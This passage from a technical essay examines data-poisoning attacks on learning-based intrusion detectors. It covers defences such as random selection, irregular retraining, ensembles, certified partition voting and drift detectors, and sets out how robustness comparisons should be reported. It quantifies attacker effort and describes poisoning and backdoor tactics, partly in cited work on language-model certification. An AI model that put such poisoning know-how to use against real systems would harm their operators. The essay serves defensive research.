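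This protection depends on the attacker poisoning a minority of intervals. In the original version of the example, the attacker added chaff in every interval, and the amount rose and fell half as much as the first measurement. Bell-shaped data remain bell-shaped under that attack, and for such data the median absolute deviation is proportional to the standard deviation in every direction, so a robust method would turn by the same 29 degrees as the ordinary one. An attacker who can send a little chaff all the time may therefore do better than one who sends large bursts.

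Viegas and colleagues describe ANTIDOTE as less susceptible to poisoning than the ordinary method, though still open to evasion. It misses a smaller share of floods for a given amount of extra traffic.

### Random selection and irregular retraining

BAE Systems also recommended that operators retrain at irregular times, choose the retraining data at random from a larger pool, and combine several learning algorithms, but it did not test these defences.

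Random selection raises the number of points the attacker has to send. If the operator admits a random tenth of the eligible points, the attacker must send about 5,450 to get 545 into the training set. But the operator also discards nine tenths of the honest traffic, so the detector adapts ten times more slowly. The attacker's share of the admitted data stays the same on average, and so does the critical share. A window ten times larger would require about as many attack points and slow adaptation about as much, with less random variation.

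Irregular retraining can be a stronger defence if the detector learns from only a short period. Suppose a site with 14,500 honest requests a day retrains every night on its latest 1,000 requests. The WebDAV exploit lies 0.179 radii beyond the boundary, so the attacker needs to supply 179 of those 1,000 requests to reach it in a single retraining. An attacker who knows the schedule can send them all in the last two hours. Without knowing the schedule, the attacker has to keep poisoned requests at 17.9% of traffic around the clock, which takes about 3,160 requests a day.

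If a detector keeps all its data and the target is near, an attacker who misjudges the retraining dates loses little, because delivering every point before a single retraining takes only slightly more points than spreading them over several. Irregular retraining has little downside for the operator in either case, as long as the gaps are not so long that the model goes out of date.

### Ensembles and withheld verdicts

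BAE Systems expected an ensemble to make attacks harder, because the attacker would have to shift several models. Its experiments offer little support for this. HMMPayl's models all learned from the same injected points, and McPAD remained hard to shift after the engineers reduced it to a single model.

It may be harder to mislead models at the same time if they learn from different kinds of traffic. Viegas and colleagues paired an anomaly detector trained on normal traffic with one trained on intrusions. Their system classifies a record as normal only if it fits the first detector and does not fit the second. If the two disagree, the system passes the record to a signature detector or a person instead of classifying it. Each detector's training window also excludes any record that the detector identifies as an outlier.

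They tested this on half an hour of traffic from 100 client machines, with three kinds of flood. For comparison, they trained a classifier that labels each record by its nearest neighbours. When the attacker got 3% of one flood's records into the training data as normal traffic, this classifier's accuracy on that flood fell to 50%. The paired system withheld its verdict on such floods instead of accepting them. Without poisoning, it withheld verdicts on between 0.04% and 0.98% of normal packets. The higher rate amounts to about 260,000 packets in half an hour, far too many to inspect by hand.

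The ban on outliers also prevents the system from learning about abrupt changes in legitimate traffic. The test used mislabelled floods and did not include points placed just inside the boundary. Each detector still adds the records it accepts to its window, so a gradual attack like the one on a centroid detector might succeed.

BAE Systems recommended running a signature detector alongside the learning one to catch known intrusions. Signatures do not depend on training traffic, so no number of injected points will get a known intrusion past them.

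### A certified minimum from a vote

None of the defences described so far comes with a proof that attacks below a certain size will fail. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to obtain such a proof for almost any learning algorithm.

1. Divide the training data into k separate parts. A fixed function of each point's own content decides which part it joins, so adding a point never moves another one.
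2. Train one model on each part. Training has to be repeatable, so that the same data always produce the same model.
3. Have every model classify the new record, and take the verdict with the most votes.

An injected point joins one part, so it can affect only one model. The worst it can do is change that model's vote.

Suppose there are 50 models, of which 40 classify the target as an intrusion and 10 as normal. Each changed vote takes one from the 40 and adds one to the 10, so 15 changes produce a tie at 25 to 25. If the operator treats a tie as an intrusion, 15 injected points cannot succeed, whatever they contain. The certified minimum is then 15, and the attacker needs at least 16 points. If a tie counts as normal, 15 points might be enough, and the certified minimum drops to 14.

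The guarantee also covers deleted points. Altering a point counts as two changes because it removes one point and adds another, possibly to a different part.

Greedy attacks give an upper limit on the number of points an attacker must inject, and certificates give a lower one, but the two can be far apart. The proof behind a certificate assumes that a single point can change any model's vote, which is very pessimistic for a centroid detector. Suppose an operator splits 1,000 training colours into 50 parts of 20, and all 50 models flag green-yellow. The certified minimum is 25. If every model has the same centre and radius as the Air Force's detector and applies the admission rule to its own part, changing one vote takes 12 points. The attacker needs 26 votes, or 312 points. A single detector trained on all 1,000 colours needs 545, so splitting the data provides the certificate but reduces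 the number of points the attacker needs by more than 200.

The number of insertions a vote can certify against also depends on the difficulty of the task. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against more than 500 insertions into a training set of 60,000. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, they could certify half against only nine insertions. A model that learns from a small part of the data can still recognise digits, but does much worse on photographs. This fits the Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang and colleagues.

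An intrusion detector could have the same problem. If 10,000 records are split among 50 models, each model is trained on about 200. If the records include 100 examples of a rare intrusion, each model gets about two of them.

### Stronger certificates since 2025

Calculating how much poison each model can withstand can strengthen the guarantee. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) does this for attackers who change the labels of training examples. It calculates how many changed labels it takes to alter each model's vote, then finds the fewest changes that would overturn the overall result. In the 40-to-10 example, if every model can withstand four changed labels but not five, overturning 16 votes takes 80 changes. The ensemble is then certified to withstand 79 changes instead of 15.

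With this method, a few large parts can be better than many small ones. On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified half of the correctly classified images against 219 changed labels with 10 models, but only 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the figures were 356 with 12 models and 82 with 1,200. These models were strongly regularised, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. With weak regularisation, more parts helped. The calculation is exact for infinitely wide neural networks but only approximate for real ones.

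The exact number of poisoned points needed is usually difficult to find. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied the fewest label changes that alter the classification of one target. This measures effort for an attacker who can only change labels, as the number of injected points does for one who can add data. They proved that the problem is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. They therefore calculated lower and upper bounds.

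Changed labels alone are a narrow threat model, since an outsider who sends traffic also controls its features. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) cover altered features, altered labels and a trigger added to the input at test time. They train thousands of models on small random subsets of the data, add random noise to each subset and combine the predictions. Each subset leaves out most of the poisoned points, and the noise obscures the attacker's changes to the rest.

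In distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, the method guaranteed correct classification of more than 45% of test images when the attacker had poisoned 2% of the training set, or about 260 images. An earlier method that added noise without sampling gave no useful guarantee when more than 0.5% of the training set was poisoned. But the proof assumes a limit on how much the attacker alters each image. On the full set of digits, doubling that limit removed nearly all the benefit of the noise.

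The defence takes a lot of computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for the digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Adding noise also lowers accuracy on clean data. The guarantee assumes an attacker who can alter existing training points but cannot insert new ones, so it does not directly cover someone who adds traffic to a detector's training data.

Some intrusions have several parts, like the seven-payload attack on a web server in the Air Force tests. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the voting certificate to a group of inputs. It calculates how many of them are guaranteed to stay correctly classified when the attacker has a single budget of poisoned points for the whole group. To detect a multi-part intrusion, a guarantee that one payload stays flagged would be enough.

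Levine and Feizi, Mohgaonkar and colleagues, and Rose and Oprea all tested their certificates on images. Intrusion detectors pose a further difficulty because they keep receiving new training data. If an attacker sent 1,000 points a day and the operator trained on all of them, a guarantee against 500 injected points would no longer hold after half a day. To maintain the guarantee, the operator would have to discard old data quickly or limit how much any one sender can contribute.

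### Drift detectors as guards

A drift detector can also defend a classifier by flagging unusual samples for people to inspect. Yang and colleagues tested this defence for malware classifiers with two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent, on one collection of Windows programs and one of Android apps. Their attacker adds a trigger to harmless files, which enter the training set with correct labels, and later adds the same trigger to malware. The attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware harmless and the drift detector does not rank it among the 500 most unusual files.

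With CADE, adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful. CADE compresses each file into a short list of numbers from which it must be able to reconstruct the file, and it keeps files of the same class close together. As poisoned files accumulate, there is too little room near the centre of the harmless class to keep them all distinguishable. Training then moves files with the trigger outwards, so malware with the trigger also starts to look unusual. The effect was stronger for the Android apps, which have about 17,000 features, than for the Windows programs, which have 2,381. Transcendent behaved similarly when it used the same kind of compression.

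Here, an attack with 200 points could fail even if 100 are enough, although injection effort is usually read as a minimum above which any attack succeeds. An attacker who cannot observe the drift detector might therefore send too many points.

The protection takes a good deal of human work. The 500 files for inspection made up about 8% of one month's Windows samples and 12% of one month's Android samples. Retraining also adds the most unusual new files to the training set, whereas an admission rule would keep them out. Yang and colleagues assume that people label these files correctly but miss small alterations.

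The attacker in these tests knew only a random 10% of the training data, and an attacker who knew more might choose the number of poisoned files better. The tests also used a trigger, so they don't show how a drift detector would cope with an attacker who slowly moves the boundary towards an unaltered intrusion.

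## When a higher attack cost shows that an algorithm is more robust

An attacker may need more injected points to get an intrusion past detector A than past detector B. This shows that A's algorithm is more robust only if five conditions hold. Both detectors must catch intrusions equally well at the same false-alarm rate, and the search for injected points must work equally well against both. The targets must be representative, a realistic attacker must be able to send every counted point as real traffic, and the data must resemble data from a real network.

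### Equal detection at equal false-alarm rates

An operator can raise a detector's injection effort just by tightening its threshold. A detector that flags everything admits no new training points, so its injection effort is infinite, but it is useless. In the earlier calculation for the centroid detector, flagging 1% of normal colours instead of 0.1% raised the effort from about 355 points to about 754. Two copies of the same algorithm with these two settings would seem to differ in robustness by a factor of about two.

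The Air Force colour comparison probably did not set the two detectors to the same false-alarm rate. The radius inferred earlier for the centroid detector flags about 0.4% of normal colours. The hidden Markov model's threshold in the 2014 experiments would flag about 1.1%, if a colour's score is roughly the product of the frequencies of its three values. If BAE Systems kept that threshold, tightening the centroid detector to the same rate would raise the number of poisoned points the attack needs from 545 to about 780, widening the gap with the hidden Markov model, which took six. The attack on the centroid detector would need only six points if the radius were so large that it flagged about five normal colours in a million. A difference in thresholds therefore can't explain a gap that large, but it could easily explain a factor of two.

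Tightening a threshold is also a problem on a real network, where intrusions are rare and false alarms can outnumber real ones. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) gives the example of one intrusion for every 100 normal events. A detector that catches 99% of intrusions and flags 1% of normal events would raise about 100 false alarms for every 99 intrusions it catches. If it flagged only 0.1% of normal events, it would raise about ten false alarms for the same 99 intrusions.

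Even at the same false-alarm rate, detectors may miss different intrusions. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) set a random forest, XGBoost (which also combines decision trees) and two neural networks to flag 1% of normal traffic. All four caught at least 99.9% of intrusions from families they had trained on. Zaro then left one family at a time out of training. On average, the random forest caught 76.2% of intrusions from the missing family, XGBoost 40.2% and the neural networks 25.8% and 22.8%.

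Such differences can distort a comparison of attack costs, because an attacker needs to inject points for an intrusion only if the detector flags it before poisoning. Suppose one detector flags all of 100 intrusions, of which 40 take five injected points each and 60 take 100 each. Its average injection effort is 62 points. A second detector misses the first 40 intrusions and needs 100 points for each of the others. Its average over the intrusions it flags is 100 points, so it looks more robust, although 40 intrusions get past it without any poisoning. BAE Systems avoided this distortion by choosing colours that every detector flagged, but its results therefore exclude colours that at least one detector missed.

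Researchers should also check the match on later traffic. When Zaro set the thresholds on earlier traffic and tested three of the detectors on later traffic, their false-alarm rates rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%.

### Equally good searches

A measured attack cost depends on the search used to find the injected points as well as on the detector. In the Air Force comparison, the worst of five searches needed about 1.5 times as many points as the best against the centroid detector, 1.7 times as many against the hidden Markov model and 28 times as many against k-means. A researcher who used only the genetic search with score reuse would have matched the best result for the hidden Markov model but overestimated the attack cost for k-means 28-fold. A comparison can therefore be unfair even if it uses the same search on every detector.

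Researchers also spend different amounts of time on each detector. BAE Systems describes trying five other methods on hidden Markov models before settling on one, but only two on support vector machines. Every search it tried against McPAD failed.

The failure to find a successful attack on McPAD could mean that McPAD is robust, or that nobody found the right search. The attack cost is therefore unknown, so McPAD can't be included in a ranking by measured effort.

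Zaro shows how to check a suspiciously good result, though for evasion rather than poisoning. Many evasion attacks follow the gradient of the detector's score, but decision trees have no gradient because their output changes in steps. Zaro first tried a search that moves each feature up or down by the largest permitted amount. This search can skip values at which a tree's classification would change, so Zaro added a second search that tests just above and below those values. The random forest still caught 99.7% of the altered intrusions under the second search, compared with 99.8% under the first.

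Both searches change one feature at a time, so they might miss a combination of changes that works. Zaro also ran an exact search over combinations, using mixed-integer programming, and it confirmed the scores of both tree-based detectors. An exact search for poisoned points would be much harder, because each candidate changes the training set and therefore the detector. Zaro still calls the worst result over all the attacks "not a certified bound", since a stronger attack could lower it.

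### What experiments can and cannot establish

Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments cannot establish security, because security concerns events that "do not just happen on average but rather only potentially may happen", and a thousand failed attacks do not rule out one that would succeed. They conclude that security needs theory, and that to be useful it must deal with a specific attack on a specific algorithm. It should state what the attacker knows and can do, find the best attack within those limits, and prove how much that attack can achieve. Barreno and colleagues had a similar aim in 2006 when they derived a lower limit on the attacker's work.

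This argument applies to claims that a detector is secure, but experiments can prove that one is vulnerable. If six injected points got green-yellow accepted, the injection effort for that detector and training set is at most six, and no later discovery can raise that limit. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the effort, and a proof can give a lower limit. To show that detector A is more robust than detector B, researchers need a lower limit for A that exceeds an upper limit for B, because even a large gap between two upper limits does not establish which detector takes more effort to attack.

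By this standard, the Air Force results show that the centroid detector resisted the attack on green-yellow better than the hidden Markov model did, if the centroid detector kept all its data and had a fixed radius. Under those conditions the greedy attack is provably optimal, so any attack needs at least 545 points, while six were enough against the hidden Markov model. The results do not show that k-means is more robust than the hidden Markov model, because the 13 points used against k-means are only an upper limit on the number needed. A better search might find an attack that takes five.

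A proof applies only when its assumptions hold. Kloft and Laskov's critical shares, for example, assume that honest traffic has a stable mean. Experiments can show how far real conditions depart from such assumptions. In one experiment, restrictions on real web requests halved the progress of Kloft and Laskov's attack.

### Easy and hard targets

An attack can be nearly certain to work on one target and usually fail on another. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured this variation on CIFAR-10 photographs. They altered 1% of the training images too slightly for a person to notice, and left the labels correct, to make the trained model put one chosen photograph of a plane into one chosen wrong class. They tried this on 100 photographs with each of nine wrong classes, and trained the model eight times for each combination.

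The attack succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, but it succeeded every time for 58.67% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time for another 17.44%. A researcher who picked five combinations at random would have a 38% chance of including none from the last group.

Xu and colleagues linked the difficulty of attacking a target to how consistently a clean model classifies it during training. They trained the model 100 times from different random starting points and recorded its prediction for each photograph after each of 40 passes through the data. If the prediction keeps changing, the photograph probably lies near a decision boundary, and a small amount of poisoned data can move the boundary past it. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 plane photographs with the most consistently correct predictions, compared with 93.83% on the 50 with the least consistently correct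 predictions.

The trained model's final confidence was a poor substitute for this measure. In one test, the model's average confidence was above 99.8% for each of two groups of photographs, but attacks succeeded 47% of the time on one group and 91% on the other. BAE Systems likewise found only a loose relationship between a payload's initial score in HMMPayl and the number of points the attack needed. Choosing targets with similar initial scores is therefore not enough to make them equally hard to attack in a comparison.

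Hard targets remained harder to attack than easy ones even with more poison. For ten of the hardest, raising the poisoned share of the training data from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 63.8% to 72.5%. For ten of the easiest, the attack succeeded 70% of the time with a share of 0.1%.

The consistency measure predicts attack success better for targets with very high or very low consistency than for those in between. Across 200 randomly chosen targets from one class, its correlation with attack success was −0.14 for one attack and −0.51 for another. The measure also failed on TinyImageNet, where attacks in one test succeeded 66% of the time on the targets with the most consistent predictions and 25% on those with the least. TinyImageNet has 200 classes with only 500 training images each, and Xu and colleagues think the model had not learned these images well enough for the measure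 to be meaningful. Nobody appears to have tested the measure on network traffic.

Xu and colleagues also calculate a lower limit on the poisoned share without running an attack. This limit is the smallest share that could produce one particular model misclassifying the target. A smaller share might produce a different model that also misclassifies the target, so the limit is not a certified minimum for that target.

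Some researchers recommend reporting success on the hardest targets, because an average makes attacks look more effective than they are in difficult cases. An operator also needs to know about the easiest targets, because an attacker may be free to choose among several intrusions. Suppose three intrusions take 1, 50 and 60 injected points against one detector and 20, 25 and 30 against another. The first detector has the higher median, but an attacker needs only one point to get one of the intrusions past it.

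### Points that an attacker could send

The Air Force attacker knew the algorithm, the training data and the detector's verdicts. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues consider such an attacker unrealistic in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021). Their most realistic attacker can guess some of the features, has no access to the training data and gets no feedback from the detector.

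The procedure for measuring injection effort checks after every point whether the detector accepts the target. A real attacker normally lacks this feedback, because the detector sends its alarms to an administrator. The attacker has to guess when the poisoning has gone far enough, and trying the intrusion too early sets off an alarm. The attacker may therefore send many more points than the measured minimum.

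Apruzzese and colleagues accept that periodic retraining gives an outsider some indirect influence over the training data, but they call exploiting this influence unfeasible for an attacker who cannot read the data, since the attacker would not know which points the detector had used. This seems too strong for a detector that trains on whatever traffic it accepts, because the attacker can make up for unused points by sending more, as with random selection. *WAPP* (2026), which deals with web firewalls that learn their rules from live traffic, treats that traffic as part of the attack surface.

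An attacker's limited knowledge could still change how detectors rank, because it may hinder attacks on some detectors more than others. An outsider needs a rough idea of the mean and the radius to attack a centroid detector. With k-means, the outsider also has to know where the nearest cluster lies, and the clusters can change at each retraining. The gap between 545 and 13 points might therefore be smaller for a less informed attacker.

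Surveys of practitioners give some idea of how much training data an attacker could control. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% said third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data were public. Published attacks often assume much more access. Of 16 poisoning studies the paper considers, 13 altered 10% to 30% of the training data and the other three altered more.

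These answers are not conclusive for intrusion detectors. Only 13.7% of the respondents' companies were in cybersecurity, and an outsider without access to a dataset can still send traffic that the operator later adds to it. Even among respondents whose training data were closed to third parties, about 17% took more than half of the data from public sources. Still, if an attacker can add no more than 5% to the training set, a detector that withstands 50% is no safer in practice than one that withstands 20%.

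The poisoned points counted must also correspond to traffic that someone could send. To make repeated retraining fast enough, BAE Systems removed the packet-reading code from HMMPayl and McPAD and worked directly with lists of numbers that represent payload bytes. Not every such list forms a request that a web server would process.

The gap is wider for detectors that use statistics about whole connections, because these statistics depend on one another and on how the other machine replies. Zaro therefore let the attacker change only 42 of 82 features and corrected impossible values, such as a minimum above the mean. If such restrictions increase the number of poisoned points needed against one detector more than another, a ranking based on unrestricted points could be wrong.

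### Traffic that resembles a real network

The Air Force tests on network data used DARPA'99, a set of simulated traffic. According to *Intrusion Detection with Machine Learning Using Open-Sourced Datasets* (2021), McHugh argued in 2000 that such datasets do not represent real networks and that an accurate simulation may be impossible.

BAE Systems replied to such criticism that it was measuring resistance, not accuracy. That justifies using the data to try out the method, but resistance also depends on the data. Suppose the training colours had varied half as much around the same mean, as they might in an oversimplified simulation. At the same false-alarm rate, the centroid detector's radius would also halve, and an attacker would need about 5,500 points instead of 545 to get green-yellow accepted. The value 255 would almost never occur in the training data. Judging by the 2014 experiments,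 the hidden Markov model would then give green-yellow a score of zero, and the admission rule would make the target unreachable. The hidden Markov model would become the more resistant detector without any change to either algorithm.

Newer benchmarks also have problems. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contain labelling errors and an unrealistic separation in time between malicious and benign traffic. It also cites a 2024 analysis by Flood and colleagues that found six recurring flaws across seven popular benchmarks, including too little variety in the features and unclear evidence of which traffic is malicious. The backdoor experiments in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* used CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

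Labelling errors can make the measured attack cost too low, because intrusions already labelled as normal in the training set act like poisoned points that the attacker did not have to supply. Duplicates can also distort the measurement, because they enlarge the training set without adding variety. Zaro started with 2,099,971 records from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and removed 384,774, or 18%, because they were exact duplicates or had the same features as a record with a different label.

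Researchers who use the same benchmark may not have the same data. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared how published studies using CIC-IDS2017 counted the records in each class, and no two sets of counts matched. It concludes that such differences make it hard to tell which detection method is better. The same differences make it hard to compare attack costs between studies.

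Recordings of real traffic would help, but they contain private information. Goldschmidt and Chudá reviewed 89 public datasets and explain that owners often remove the payloads before sharing a recording, which makes it useless for testing detectors such as HMMPayl. Most public datasets therefore come from laboratory networks. Real networks also differ in their users, layout and traffic patterns, so an operator choosing between two detectors would do best to repeat the comparison on local traffic.

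### What a sound comparison would report

A sound comparison would set every detector to the same false-alarm rate, check that rate on later traffic and report how many intrusions each detector misses before any attack. It would test several targets and report the full range of results, including the lowest result and the number of unreachable targets. For each target, it would report the fewest poisoned points known to succeed and a certified minimum, which is the number of points proved to be too few. The table gives an invented example for one target.

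| Detector | Certified minimum | Cheapest known attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 points | 300 points |
| B | 5 points | 30 points |

Detector A is more robust here, because 30 points are enough against B but provably too few against A. If the smallest known attack on B took 60 points and the smallest known attack on A took 300, the order would be uncertain, because the true minimum might be 41 points for A and 60 for B.

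Both limits have to apply to the same detector and the same attacker. A certificate for an ensemble of models does not cover a single model trained on all the data. A certificate that allows for any injected points also holds when an admission rule restricts them, but an attack that ignores the rule gives no upper limit for a detector that enforces it.

Many detectors have no useful certificate. For these, researchers can report the smallest number of poisoned points known to force a misclassification as an upper limit on the number needed. They can also report every search they tried and how long each one ran, so that others can look for an attack that uses fewer points.
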